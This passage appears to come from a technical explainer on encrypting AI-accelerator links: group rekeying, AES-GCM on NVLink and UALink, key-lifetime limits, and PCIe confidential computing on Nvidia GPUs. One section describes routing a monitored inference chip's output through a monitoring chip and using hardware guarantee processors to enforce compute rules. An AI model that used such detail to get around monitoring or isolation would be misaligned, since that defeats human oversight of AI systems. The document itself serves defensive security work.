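Giving each sender its own key avoids both problems. McGrew and Weis considered separate arrangements for each sender unmanageable when there are many senders, but deriving the keys removes much of the difficulty. An accelerator would still have to store the last counter value from each sender, which takes 800 kilobytes for 100,000 senders at 8 bytes each.

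### Removing a chip from the group

Operators have to remove chips that fail or that they suspect of being compromised. If chips last five years on average, a cluster of 131,072 loses about 72 per day. (This number is 2<sup>17</sup>, which simplifies the arithmetic below.)

When a chip is removed from a system with pairwise keys, the remaining chips erase the keys they shared with it. With a group key, every remaining chip needs a new key. The simplest method wraps the new key separately for each of the 131,071 remaining chips, which takes 13 seconds at 10,000 wraps per second. That is probably fast enough for ordinary failures, since 72 removals a day would occupy the HSM for only 16 minutes. It is less suitable for a suspect chip, which could receive nearly 12 terabytes over NVLink in those 13 seconds.

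Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999), in *Key Management for Multicast*, recommend a faster method, the logical key tree. Take eight chips, A to H. Each has its own key, which only it and the HSM know. Neighboring chips also share the keys AB, CD, EF and GH, each half of the group shares ABCD or EFGH, and all eight share the group key. To remove chip F, the HSM has to replace EF, EFGH and the group key:

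1. It encrypts a new EF key under E's own key.
2. It encrypts a new EFGH key twice, under the new EF key for chip E and under the GH key for chips G and H.
3. It encrypts a new group key twice, under the new EFGH key and under the ABCD key.

That makes five messages, and F can't read any of them. Doubling the number of chips adds one level to the tree and two messages to each removal, so removing one of *n* chips takes 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 1 messages. With 131,072 chips, a removal takes 33 messages, and each chip stores 18 keys. Putting several keys in the same message reduces the number of messages to 17.

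The tree also protects against removed chips that pool their keys. Wallner and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip stores every other chip's secret number but not its own. To remove chip 20, the server tells the chips to compute the new key from number 20, which only chip 20 lacks. This takes a single unencrypted message, but two removed chips can regain access by giving each other the missing numbers.

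An operator can arrange the tree to match the building, with each rack on its own branch. The key for that branch can then protect traffic within the rack, and removing the whole rack takes no more work than removing one chip. Removing many chips scattered across the tree takes much more work, and in the worst case nearly as much as sending every remaining chip its key separately.

Smyslov and Weis forbid sending a new traffic key in the same message that changes the group's membership. The old group key protects that message, so a chip being removed could still read the new traffic key, which therefore has to go in a second message. Senders may also need to wait until the other chips have the new key before using it, and receivers have to keep the old key for a short time to decrypt packets already on the way. An accelerator therefore needs at least two key slots for each channel. The removed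 chip can still read traffic until the last sender switches to the new key.

### Excluding chips without updating the others

A chip that is switched off during a tree update misses the new keys and may be unable to decrypt the next update, in which case it has to contact the HSM individually. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) presents a method called subset difference for devices such as DVD players, which are often offline and can't change their stored keys. Subset difference is a form of broadcast encryption, in which every device receives the same message but only chosen devices can decrypt it.

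The method uses the same kind of tree, but with a key for every group that consists of one branch minus a smaller branch inside it. To exclude F from the eight chips above, the HSM encrypts the new group key once, under the key for "everyone except F". To exclude both C and F, it encrypts the group key twice, under the keys for "ABCD except C" and "EFGH except F". Excluding *r* chips takes at most 2*r* − 1 ciphertexts, and about 1.25*r* on average if the excluded chips are randomly scattered.

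Each of 131,072 chips belongs to about 524,000 such groups, too many for it to store every key. Naor and colleagues therefore derive the keys from labels. Each branch starts with a random label. A one-way function turns a branch's label into three values: a key for the group that leaves out that branch, and a label for each of the two smaller branches below it.

For groups taken from the whole tree, chip F receives the labels for ABCD, GH and E, which let it compute the key for any group that leaves out some part of those three branches. It can't compute the labels for EFGH, EF or F, so it can't compute the key for any group that excludes it. It also receives two labels for groups within EFGH, one for groups within EF, and one key for use when no chip is excluded, for a total of seven. In a tree of *n* chips, each chip stores ½(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>2</sup> + ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 1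 labels and keys. For 131,072 chips that is 154, which take up about 5 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. The HSM can derive all the starting labels from a single master key.

| Method, for 131,072 chips | Stored in each chip | Messages to remove one chip | Messages to remove 100 scattered chips together | Can a chip miss an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate delivery | 2 keys | 131,071 | 130,972 | Yes |
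| Logical key tree | 18 keys | 33 | About 2,000 | No, it must ask for the missing keys |
| Subset difference | 154 labels | 1 | At most 199 | Yes |

Subset difference suits a stable cluster that rarely excludes a chip, because the HSM must exclude every previously removed chip again each time it sends a new key. At 72 removals per day, about 26,000 chips would be excluded after a year, and each new group key might need 30,000 ciphertexts until the operator issued new labels to all the chips. A key tree is better for frequent changes, because each removal takes 33 messages and the HSM doesn't have to exclude that chip again. Smyslov and Weis's standard also gives a worked example of the key tree but mentions subset difference only as a possible alternative.

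A technician could also record encrypted traffic, then extract the labels from a replacement chip installed later and decrypt the recording. Naor and colleagues prevent this by excluding all unused positions in the tree until the operator assigns them. If the operator fills positions in order, the unused ones add the equivalent of at most 17 exclusions. With a key tree, the HSM instead changes the group key whenever a chip joins.

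### Keys as permission to communicate

A chip can't read a channel without the channel's key, so whoever assigns the keys also decides which chips can communicate. To set up the forum proposal's example of a monitored inference chip, an operator could give that chip a key shared only with the monitoring chip, and give the monitoring chip another key shared with the server that replies to customers. The inference chip then can't send a readable answer directly to the server. The proposal's author also suggested isolating dangerous experimental systems this way, but preferred a physical air gap.

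This works only if the hardware blocks outgoing unencrypted data. Otherwise, the inference chip could send its answer to the server in plaintext. The direction of traffic needs a separate rule. An AES-GCM key can both encrypt and decrypt, so the hardware must restrict a key slot for incoming data to decryption.

If chip A is permitted to communicate with B, and B with C, then B can decrypt A's data and encrypt it again for C. The operator has to trust B to forward only what it should, and has to trust a network switch that adds up numbers from several chips in the same way. *Technical Options* points out that such a switch has to decrypt the data first, so it needs keys and the same protection as the chips.

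### Enforcing limits in hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose using encrypted links to enforce rules on AI development, including international agreements. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source chip called a guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, report on how people use the chip, or block forbidden uses. *Technical Options*, the second part of the same project, describes how these processors would form a cluster:

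1. The operator declares which chips need to send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission and for the receivers' public keys. In a decentralized version, it looks up the public keys in a local table and needs no permission.
3. It creates a random session key and loads it into its outgoing encryption circuit.
4. It encrypts the session key separately under each approved receiver's public key and sends out the results.
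5. The receivers decrypt the session key, check the approval if the rules require it, and load the key into their incoming circuits.

The authority could also set bandwidth or time limits. If all 100,000 chips in a cluster needed to send data to each other, step 4 would take about 10 billion public-key encryptions. *Technical Options* suggests that a central service could reduce this work.

A related proposal, Fixed Set, would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Sending the two terabytes of gradients from the trillion-weight model would take at least 33 minutes per training step if a group of 72 chips shared the limit, but only 28 seconds if each chip had its own. In either case, a thief could take the model's one terabyte of weights in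 17 minutes or less, so the limit would hinder joint training much more than theft.

The main objection is that whoever controls the rules gains power over everyone who owns the chips. An authority could refuse to approve a rival's cluster, for instance. Guarantee processors might also disable a chip unless it installs regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, so withholding an update would shut the chip down. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a global system would have significant potential for abuse.

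Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could require several major states to approve every rule, which would make it hard for one government to pursue its own political goals. Alternatively, the chips could only verify claims about how they are used, without blocking anything, which would give governments no new means of coercion. They also suggest permanent rights, such as the right to run small clusters without a license.

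Requiring several approvals protects a chip's owner well against a single government, but not against rules that all the approving governments want. The permanent rights would help, although any loophole in them would be hard to close. Verification alone avoids most of the problem, but other states must then notice and respond to violations themselves. These problems don't arise if a company sets the key policy only for its own chips.

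These proposals are also far from ready. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites recent reviews that found most enforcement mechanisms to be policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip-level networking limits as speculative, but expects limits imposed by outside equipment to be possible in the near term. For example, *Technical Options* suggests using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. The card could control traffic to other servers but not NVLink traffic, which doesn't pass through it.

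## Encrypting packets at terabytes per second

Once two chips share a key, they have to encrypt and decrypt every packet with it without slowing the link. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink while receiving data at the same rate. If the 900 gigabytes are all data and each packet carries 128 bytes of it, the GPU sends about 7 billion packets per second. The calculations below make the same assumptions, except where they use a different packet size.

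### The path of one packet

Suppose GPU 17 sends 128 bytes of activations to GPU 42 through a switch, and only the two GPUs have the key. With AES-GCM, the packet takes this path:

1. GPU 17 writes a header with the source, destination and length. The switch needs this information for routing, so the header stays unencrypted.
2. The GPU takes the next number from a 64-bit counter and puts a 32-bit sender number in front of it. Together they form the 96-bit nonce. NIST's *SP 800-38D* (2007), the standard for AES-GCM, suggests this split.
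3. It adds a block number to the nonce and encrypts the result with AES, once for every 16 bytes of data. The eight results form the random-looking stream, which the GPU XORs with the data.
4. It computes a 16-byte tag from the header and the encrypted data, and masks the tag with a ninth AES result.
5. The switch reads the header and forwards the packet.
6. GPU 42 computes the tag for itself. If it matches, the GPU writes the decrypted data to its memory.

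Because the tag covers the header, an attacker can read the destination but can't change it unnoticed. The tag must not cover any header field that switches legitimately change along the way, such as a congestion mark.

GPU 42 can start decrypting a packet before it has finished computing the tag, but it must hold back the decrypted data until the tags match. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes of Operation in the SP 800-38 Series* (2023) warns of attacks on systems that release data too early. The wait is longer for bigger packets. Each of the B200's 18 NVLink links carries 50 gigabytes per second, so 128 bytes take 2.6 nanoseconds to arrive and a kilobyte takes about 20.

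If the tags differ, the receiver discards the packet and reports an error. Ordinary noise shouldn't cause this, because links also use checksums to find damaged packets and request them again. A packet with a correct checksum and a wrong tag therefore suggests tampering, a hardware fault or mismatched keys. A reasonable policy is to log the first failure and shut down the channel after several, but an attacker can then interrupt a training run by corrupting enough packets to trigger a shutdown. Nvidia explicitly excludes denial of service from its threat model (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

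### A tag in small numbers

AES-GCM computes tags with a secret multiplier that it derives from the key. In a small example with arithmetic modulo 11, the multiplier is 3 and three encrypted blocks have the values 4, 7 and 2. The sender multiplies 4 by 3 and adds 7, multiplies the result by 3 and adds 2, then multiplies by 3 once more to get 1. The sender then adds a mask, say 5, to get the tag 6. If an attacker changes the 7 to an 8, the receiver computes a tag of 4 and rejects the packet. The real calculation uses 128-bit numbers, with XOR in place of addition, and includes the header and the lengths.

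The mask depends on the nonce, so a repeated nonce repeats the mask. Suppose two packets with the single blocks 4 and 9 both use the mask 5, and their tags are 6 and 10. An eavesdropper who subtracts the first tag from the second removes the mask and learns that the difference between the blocks, 5, times the multiplier is 4, modulo 11, so the multiplier must be 3. With the multiplier, the attacker can alter recorded packets and give them valid tags. For this reason, NIST considers unique nonces almost as important as a secret key.

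### 56 blocks per nanosecond

A B200 sending at full speed has to encrypt about 56 blocks of 16 bytes every nanosecond. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds of scrambling. A pipelined circuit has separate hardware for each round, like stations on an assembly line, and finishes one block per clock cycle. At 2 gigahertz that is two blocks per nanosecond, so the GPU needs about 28 such circuits for outgoing data and another 28 for incoming data. Each packet also needs a ninth AES result for its tag, but this doesn't raise the total if the tags have to fit within the 900 gigabytes per second, because each tag then takes the place of one block of data.

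The circuits can work in parallel because each AES calculation is independent of the others, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) points out. The sender can also compute the stream before the data is ready, since the stream depends only on the key and the nonce. Encryption then delays the data by little more than one XOR. The sender can compute parts of a tag in parallel too. In the example above, it could prepare the powers of 3 in advance (3, 9 and 5, modulo 11), multiply all three blocks at once, and add up 4 × 5, 7 × 9 and 2 × 3. The total is 89, which again leaves a remainder of 1.

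Secure-IC sells an engine, *UALinkSec ENGINE*, that encrypts up to 800 gigabits per second for UALink, an open standard for scale-up links. Nine of them would have enough throughput for one direction of a B200's NVLink traffic. Earlier research, such as *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), assumed much lower throughput. That paper modeled a GPU that encrypted its memory with one engine per memory controller. This is the usual number because engines take up chip area, use energy and make cooling harder. Together, the engines encrypted 48 gigabytes per second, about a nineteenth of what the B200 sends over NVLink.

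There are few published measurements of the chip area and energy that encryption requires. Graphcore's additions occupied less than 1 percent of its chip, but they only had to match the speed of a PCIe link. An NVLink version needs many times the throughput and would probably be larger. Each picojoule used per bit would add about 7 watts in each direction, on a GPU that draws roughly 1,000 watts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* guesses that AI developers would tolerate security hardware that raises costs by 1 or 2 percent, or by 5 percent if regulations required it.

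### The price of a tag

Tags use bandwidth as well as circuits. A 16-byte tag adds 12.5 percent to a 128-byte packet but only 1.6 percent to a one-kilobyte packet. UALink uses fixed payloads of 64 and 640 bytes, according to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025), so one tag per payload would add 25 percent to the smaller size and 2.5 percent to the larger.

Letting a single tag cover several packets saves bandwidth. With one tag for every eight packets of 128 bytes, the overhead falls to 1.6 percent, but the receiver can't safely use the first packet until the eighth has arrived.

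Shorter tags are another option, but an attacker is more likely to guess them. SP 800-38D allows 4-byte tags only if the key changes after at most 32,768 received packets of this size, a limit a B200 would reach in 5 microseconds. With 8-byte tags, the key would last 0.6 seconds. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) says the revised standard will remove tags shorter than 12 bytes, which rules out both lengths.

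A 12-byte tag adds 9.4 percent overhead and looks strong enough for short packets. By NIST's approximation, the best known forgery against a packet of this size succeeds with a probability of about 10 in 2<sup>96</sup>. An attacker who sent nothing but forgeries at the link's full speed for a year would have about a 1 in 36 billion chance of getting one accepted, and the receiver should have shut down the channel long before then. The danger is that successful forgeries leak information about the secret multiplier, which makes further forgeries easier. Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson (2026), in *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)*, propose a variant that fixes this by using two secret multipliers and deriving new ones for every nonce.

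Designers could also leave out the tag. The UALink security module described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing UALink* makes authentication optional. Without authentication, gradients and weights are vulnerable to the bit-flipping attack described earlier.

### Repeated, lost and reordered packets

If an attacker records a packet and resends it later, its tag is still valid. When the packet holds a partial sum, the receiver might add an old number to a new calculation and corrupt the model without any visible error. Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) urge NIST to make replay protection a strong requirement, partly because people who design software that runs over a secure link tend to assume the link already has it.

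If a link delivers every packet in order, the sender and receiver can each count packets and use the count as the nonce. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia's receiver ignores any nonce the sender supplies and uses its own counter. A replayed packet fails the tag check because the counter has changed. The sender also doesn't need to transmit the counter, which saves 8 bytes per packet. However, if one packet is lost, the two counters no longer match and every later packet fails the check.

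If the network can lose or reorder packets, each packet carries its counter value, and the receiver remembers the highest value it has accepted and which of the values just below it have arrived. With a window of 64 values and a highest value of 1,000, the receiver accepts a late packet numbered 998, rejects a second copy of it, and rejects number 930 as too old. The receiver must check a packet's tag before updating this record, because otherwise a forged packet with a very high number would make it reject all genuine traffic.

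A window of 64 packets is too small for a fast link. If packets can arrive a microsecond out of order, the window has to cover about 400 packets on one 50-gigabyte-per-second link, or 7,000 if all 18 links share a counter.

Retransmission is safe if the sender keeps the encrypted packet and sends the same bits again. UALink's link layer retransmits packets below the encryption layer, so the accelerators' security circuits don't have to be involved. Encrypting the packet again is dangerous if a program has changed the data in the meantime and the sender reuses the old counter value, because the sender then encrypts two different messages under one nonce. A sender that encrypts again should therefore always use a new counter value.

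### When the counter runs out

A 32-bit packet counter would run out in 0.6 seconds on a B200, while a 64-bit counter would last about 83 years. Random nonces would avoid counting, but two might match by chance, so NIST limits their use to 2<sup>32</sup> packets per key, which a B200 would also send in 0.6 seconds.

Counters avoid that limit, but a chip may lose its counter value when it restarts. NIST requires a module that can't recover its counter after a power loss to get a new key before encrypting again. For an accelerator, the simplest rule is to erase all session keys at every reset.

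### How much data one key can protect

The limit on how much data one key can protect comes from AES itself. Under a given key, AES never turns two different inputs into the same output, so the blocks of its stream are all different, whereas random blocks would occasionally match. Among *s* random 128-bit blocks there are about *s*<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is about *s*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>129</sup>. An eavesdropper who knows much of the data can notice the missing matches, which reveals a little about the rest. The same formula is an upper bound on the eavesdropper's advantage in telling the stream from random bits.

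An operator has to choose an acceptable risk. SP 800-38D allows a 2<sup>−32</sup> chance, about 1 in 4 billion, that a nonce repeats. Applying that figure here gives *s*<sup>2</sup> = 2<sup>97</sup>, so *s* is about 400 trillion blocks. A B200 sends that much in about two hours. With a separate key for each of its 18 links, each key lasts 35 hours. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) also counts the extra AES result for each packet's tag, which reduces the two hours to one and three-quarters.

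Nvidia's white paper gives a very different limit. It says the key must be replaced after 2<sup>96</sup> − 1 nonces, and doesn't mention the bound on data. At 7 billion packets per second, the nonces would last 357 billion years, so a customer who scheduled key replacement by this figure would never replace a key. The white paper also says that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically under a policy that customers can adjust, so actual systems may well replace keys early enough.

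The standards bodies don't agree on a limit either. John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, compared several limits in a reply to Dworkin's public mailing-list notice, *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* (2025). Mattsson also calculated that an eavesdropper could in theory recover *s*<sup>2</sup>/(1.39 × 2<sup>128</sup>) bits of the data.

| Limit | Blocks per key | Time for a B200 to reach it | Most an eavesdropper could learn |
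|---|---|---|---|
| QUIC, an internet protocol | 2<sup>35</sup> | 0.6 seconds | 2<sup>−58</sup> bits |
| Risk of 2<sup>−32</sup> | 2<sup>48.5</sup> | 2 hours | A three-billionth of a bit |
| ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency | 2<sup>59</sup> | 119 days | 0.0007 bits |
| SP 800-38D | 2<sup>64</sup> | 10 years | 0.7 bits |

SP 800-38D calls its limit reasonable for most applications, although the bound has reached one half by then. NIST's later report says operators must change keys well before that point. It also notes that a related authentication method has a limit of 2<sup>48</sup> blocks, which a 400-gigabit link reaches in about 25 hours. A B200 would reach it in 83 minutes. Mattsson considers QUIC's limit far stricter than necessary and wants NIST to adopt the French limit.

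### Many keys, many chances

Changing keys every two hours doesn't keep the total risk at 2<sup>−32</sup>, because an attacker can attack each key in turn. Günther and colleagues therefore forbid using single-key limits for systems that change keys. Ignoring forgeries, their bound for many keys is the total number of blocks times the largest number of blocks under any one key, divided by 2<sup>127</sup>. It assumes that each key comes with a secret random number that the sender XORs into every nonce.

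This bound is about 4 in a million for one B200 that runs at full speed for a year and changes keys every two hours, and 0.3 for the hypothetical site with 72,000 accelerators. Keeping a single GPU's yearly total below 2<sup>−32</sup> would require a new key every 0.4 seconds.

Mattsson's formula suggests that the practical danger is small despite those figures. The theoretical leak across all the site's keys is about a tenth of a bit per year, and it falls to a thousandth of a bit if the site changes keys every minute. That rate therefore seems ample, and it also limits the damage from a stolen key.

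A larger cipher block would nearly remove the problem. NIST asked in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) whether to add variants for the fastest applications, and in June 2026 it proposed wGCM, a version with 256-bit blocks. By the same reasoning, a B200 using wGCM would need quadrillions of years to reach a risk of 2<sup>−32</sup>. NIST had not yet written a draft of the standard, and existing AES circuits don't support the larger block.

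### Changing keys without stopping traffic

With the two key slots per channel mentioned earlier, a chip can change keys without a pause. A bit in the packet header says which slot to use:

1. Both chips load the new key into the empty slot while traffic continues under the old key.
2. The receiver confirms that it is ready.
3. The sender flips the bit and starts a new counter. From then on, it encrypts only with the new key.
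4. The receiver uses the old key for packets still on the way, then erases it.

Within a rack, the last step can follow very quickly. The UALink Consortium aims for a request and its response to take less than a microsecond, and a link running at 50 gigabytes per second sends only 50 kilobytes in a microsecond. The authentication tag has to cover the header bit, or an attacker could flip the bit and make the receiver use the wrong key.

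Both chips can put the current key through a one-way function to get the next one, so the HSM doesn't have to deliver a key every minute. If the chips erase each old key, a thief who extracts the current key can't decrypt traffic recorded under earlier keys. The thief can still compute later keys, so the chips should also do a fresh key exchange from time to time.

### Encrypting each link or the whole path

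In the packet's path above, encryption ran end to end, and the switch never had a key. The alternative is to encrypt each link separately. The switch then decrypts every packet, reads it, and encrypts it again for the next link.

Link-by-link encryption needs only one key per cable, and both ends can count packets in order. It can also hide the headers from anyone who taps a cable. But it exposes all the data inside the switch, which therefore needs the same attestation and physical protection as an accelerator. In a rack of 72 B200s, the switches would also need about 4,000 pipelined AES circuits, on top of those in the GPUs, to decrypt and re-encrypt everything at full speed.

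End-to-end encryption keeps the switch out of the trusted system, but anyone who controls the switch can still see which chips communicate, when, and how much data they send. The switch also can't add up the chips' partial results, because it can't read them. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism across eight chips, each chip sends about 115 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. If the switch did the adding, each chip would send its partial results only once, or about 66 gigabytes. At full speed, this would take 73 milliseconds instead of 127.

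Copying is less of a problem, because a switch can send the same encrypted packet to every receiver that has the sender's key. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that programs on Blackwell that rely on the switch to copy data fall back to a method that doesn't use this feature.

UALink has the same conflict, because its first version specified end-to-end encryption and the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* now include computation inside the network. An operator could give a switch keys only for the data it adds up and keep everything else encrypted end to end. A compromised switch would then expose partial sums of activations and gradients, but not weights sent between chips.

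## Protecting the PCIe path from host to accelerator

Before accelerators can exchange weights, the host must load them over PCIe, normally in plaintext. If eight GPUs share the hypothetical one-terabyte model, each receives 125 gigabytes this way. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that devices that record PCIe traffic are commonly used to test new chips, so a technician could easily get one and copy the weights.

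In Nvidia's current method, software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts data before it reaches the PCIe link. A newer method encrypts the link in hardware, but operating system and driver support for it was still incomplete in 2026.

### Loading a block of weights into an H100

The processor keeps all devices out of a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from there. Instead, the virtual machine sets aside a staging buffer, an area of unprotected memory that both the GPU and the host can read, and puts only encrypted data in it. Loading a block of weights takes six steps:

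1. The virtual machine decrypts the block in its private memory, using the weight-file key it received after attestation.
2. Nvidia's CUDA driver encrypts the block again with AES-GCM. It uses a session key that it shares with one of the GPU's copy engines, the circuits that move data into and out of GPU memory.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and its authentication tag to the staging buffer.
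4. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to a protected region of the GPU's memory.
6. The copy engine puts an encrypted completion signal in the staging buffer, and the driver decrypts it and continues.

The CUDA driver is closed source, so Gu and colleagues partly inferred its role from the keys it requests and its calls to an encryption library.

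Answers take the same route in reverse. The protected region covers most of the GPU's memory, and a firewall keeps the host out of it. The copy engine encrypts everything it moves from protected to unprotected memory. Once the circuits that run the model have accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks them from all other memory. This is stricter than Graphcore's ITX, in which the program chose whether to encrypt each packet.

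Nvidia wanted existing programs to run unchanged, and most do. Some fail because the GPU can't access private memory. For example, a program can no longer register its own memory for the GPU to read directly (Nvidia, 2025, release notes for driver version 580). The host's processor also has to encrypt data at its end, which limits transfer speed.

### The 44 session keys

When an H100 starts in confidential mode, the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, agree on a master secret in an SPDM session. They derive 44 session keys from it:

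| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| System processor, which manages the GPU | 2 | Commands from the driver, and replies |
| System processor | 2 | Small memory transfers, one key per direction |
| System processor | 2 | Reports of two kinds of memory fault |
| Secure processor, which checks commands | 4 | Data and command signatures, with separate pairs for the kernel and for users' programs |
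| Secure processor | 2 | Commands to erase memory |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with four keys per engine: one per direction for the kernel, and one per direction for users' programs |

Separate keys for each direction prevent the two ends from using the same nonce under one key. Several channels can share a copy engine's keys, but each channel keeps its own counters, so counters on different channels must never produce the same nonce.

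Separate keys also limit the damage from a leak. An attacker who steals one copy-engine key can read only the data moving in one direction through that engine. A compromised program can misuse its own keys, but it can't use them to sign commands as the kernel driver. Earlier drivers signed memory-erasing commands with the same key as other kernel commands, but Nvidia later gave the erasing commands their own keys.

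This separation doesn't help if an attacker takes over the virtual machine's kernel, because the driver there negotiates the master secret, and anyone who has that secret can derive all 44 keys.

The CUDA driver, which runs inside each user's program, obtains keys from two groups that together contain 18 of the 44 keys, including the copy-engine keys that would protect the weights. Gu and colleagues observed this by replacing OpenSSL, the encryption library the driver uses, with a modified copy. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the private keys are in key slots the hypervisor can't access, but that doesn't stop software in the virtual machine from accessing them.

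### Protecting the commands

The GPU also receives commands over PCIe, such as instructions to copy or erase specific memory. An attacker who could forge these commands might not need to read the weights in transit. Gu and colleagues traced how Nvidia protects the commands that move memory pages between the host and the GPU.

The driver first signs a fixed set of commands and leaves them in a staging buffer. The secure processor checks the signatures and sets up 16 pairs of channels, whose command queues are in the GPU's protected memory. In each pair, one channel decrypts the next batch of commands into protected memory and then runs it. The other tracks the first channel's progress and prepares it for the following batch. From then on, the host can access only encrypted batches.

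The secure processor can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt, so its own signals back to the driver are unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find out why Nvidia designed it this way.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested whether this system protects everything that crosses PCIe. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers. They also read the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could.

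Researchers tested the firewall by reading the 16-megabyte address range through which the host controls the GPU, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the 4.2 million reads returned zero. This figure somewhat overstates the firewall's effect, because most of the reads returned errors even in normal mode, but the number that returned actual values still fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Nvidia doesn't document what most of the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why those registers must stay readable.

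The host has other ways to reach a GPU. Servers contain a small management computer that technicians can log in to remotely, and chips have debugging ports. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode disables the debugging port and gives the management computer only basic information about the GPU's health.

The researchers then examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU:

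| Data path | What the host can see or change | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths | Encrypt this metadata too |
| Small memory transfers | Possibly their size, from how long they take | Make every request take the same time, or add random delays |
| Memory fault reports | When a new fault occurs | None, since faults are rare and the risk is low |
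| Commands that move memory pages | Queue pointers and completion signals of the secure processor | Encrypt them |
| Commands that erase memory | The commands themselves, and the completion signals | Protect the channel better |
| CUDA data and programs | Unknown | None |

The metadata for the system processor's commands is easy to find. The driver keeps a table of addresses in unprotected memory, and the first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can therefore search for the table by checking whether each 4,096-byte page begins with its own address. The test machine had 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 17 million pages, which a program can scan quickly. The attacker can then use the table to locate the command queue, watch each command enter and leave it, and sometimes infer a command's type from its length.

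The attacker can also change the pointers that mark the next command. Gu and colleagues say this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although the attacker can't write new ones without the key. A false completion signal might also make the driver treat memory as erased when the GPU hasn't erased it. The researchers described these as possible attacks and reported them to Nvidia.

None of these leaks exposed weights or activations. However, the weights themselves travel through CUDA, the path whose security the researchers could not assess.

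### Which Nvidia modes can replace their keys

The release notes for version 580 list several exceptions to the automatic key replacement that Nvidia's white paper describes:

| Mode in release 580 | New keys without a restart? |
|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU, such as the H100 | Apparently yes |
| One Blackwell B200 | No |
| One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | No |
| Eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | No |

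The entry for a single Hopper GPU is an inference from the notes, where Nvidia tells customers to replace keys often "in supported modes" and excludes every mode except this one. An early general release for the H100 lacked the feature, and Nvidia told customers to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new keys. Nvidia gives the same advice for Protected PCIe mode in release 580.

Nvidia warns that without new keys, a copy engine's transfers will fail when its nonces run out. A key would reach its data limit much sooner. At 10 gigabytes per second, one copy-engine key would take about a week to reach the 2<sup>−32</sup> risk level described earlier, and about 29 years to reach the French limit. An operator who prefers the stricter limit would have to restart a busy virtual machine and reload the model every week.

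These restrictions may no longer apply. Release 580 did not include the mode that gives one virtual machine up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia has since introduced it. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia's post on that mode, doesn't mention key replacement, so customers should check the release notes for their own version.

### Encrypting the link in hardware

With staging buffers, programmers must identify all the data that needs protection and write code to encrypt it. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to overlook something, and their findings support the claim. Two PCIe standards take a different approach. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects traffic with AES-GCM circuits at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine admit a device to its protected environment, so that the device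 can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

A trusted component on the host's processor, called the security manager, sets up the connection. On AMD processors it is firmware in a separate coprocessor. On Intel and Arm processors it is software that runs in a protected mode, according to the Linux kernel's merge notes. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The security manager uses SPDM to check the device's identity and firmware and to open a secure session with it.
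2. It installs matching IDE keys at both ends of the link. The messages go through a mailbox in the device that the host can access, but the secure session protects their contents.
3. The circuits at both ends begin to encrypt traffic.
4. The host assigns the device to a virtual machine, and TDISP locks the device's settings so that the host can't change them.
5. The virtual machine examines the evidence about the device and accepts or rejects it.
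6. If it accepts, the device marks its packets as trusted, and the processor lets them access that virtual machine's private memory.

If the host's operating system installed the IDE keys, the virtual machine would have to trust the host. When the security manager manages the keys instead, neither the host nor the virtual machine's drivers need them. On Intel's processors, some software still handles the keys, but it is separate from the operating systems and users' programs.

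Command queues could also move from staging buffers to private memory, which would hide most of the metadata that Gu and colleagues found. But the virtual machine would have to trust the GPU more. A compromised GPU can read only what the virtual machine puts in a staging buffer, but with TDISP it could read any private memory that the processor has opened to it.

IDE protects data only while it crosses the PCIe link. If the virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them, their security in host memory still depends on the processor's memory encryption, which TEE.fail exploited to steal keys.

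### What the hardware method needs

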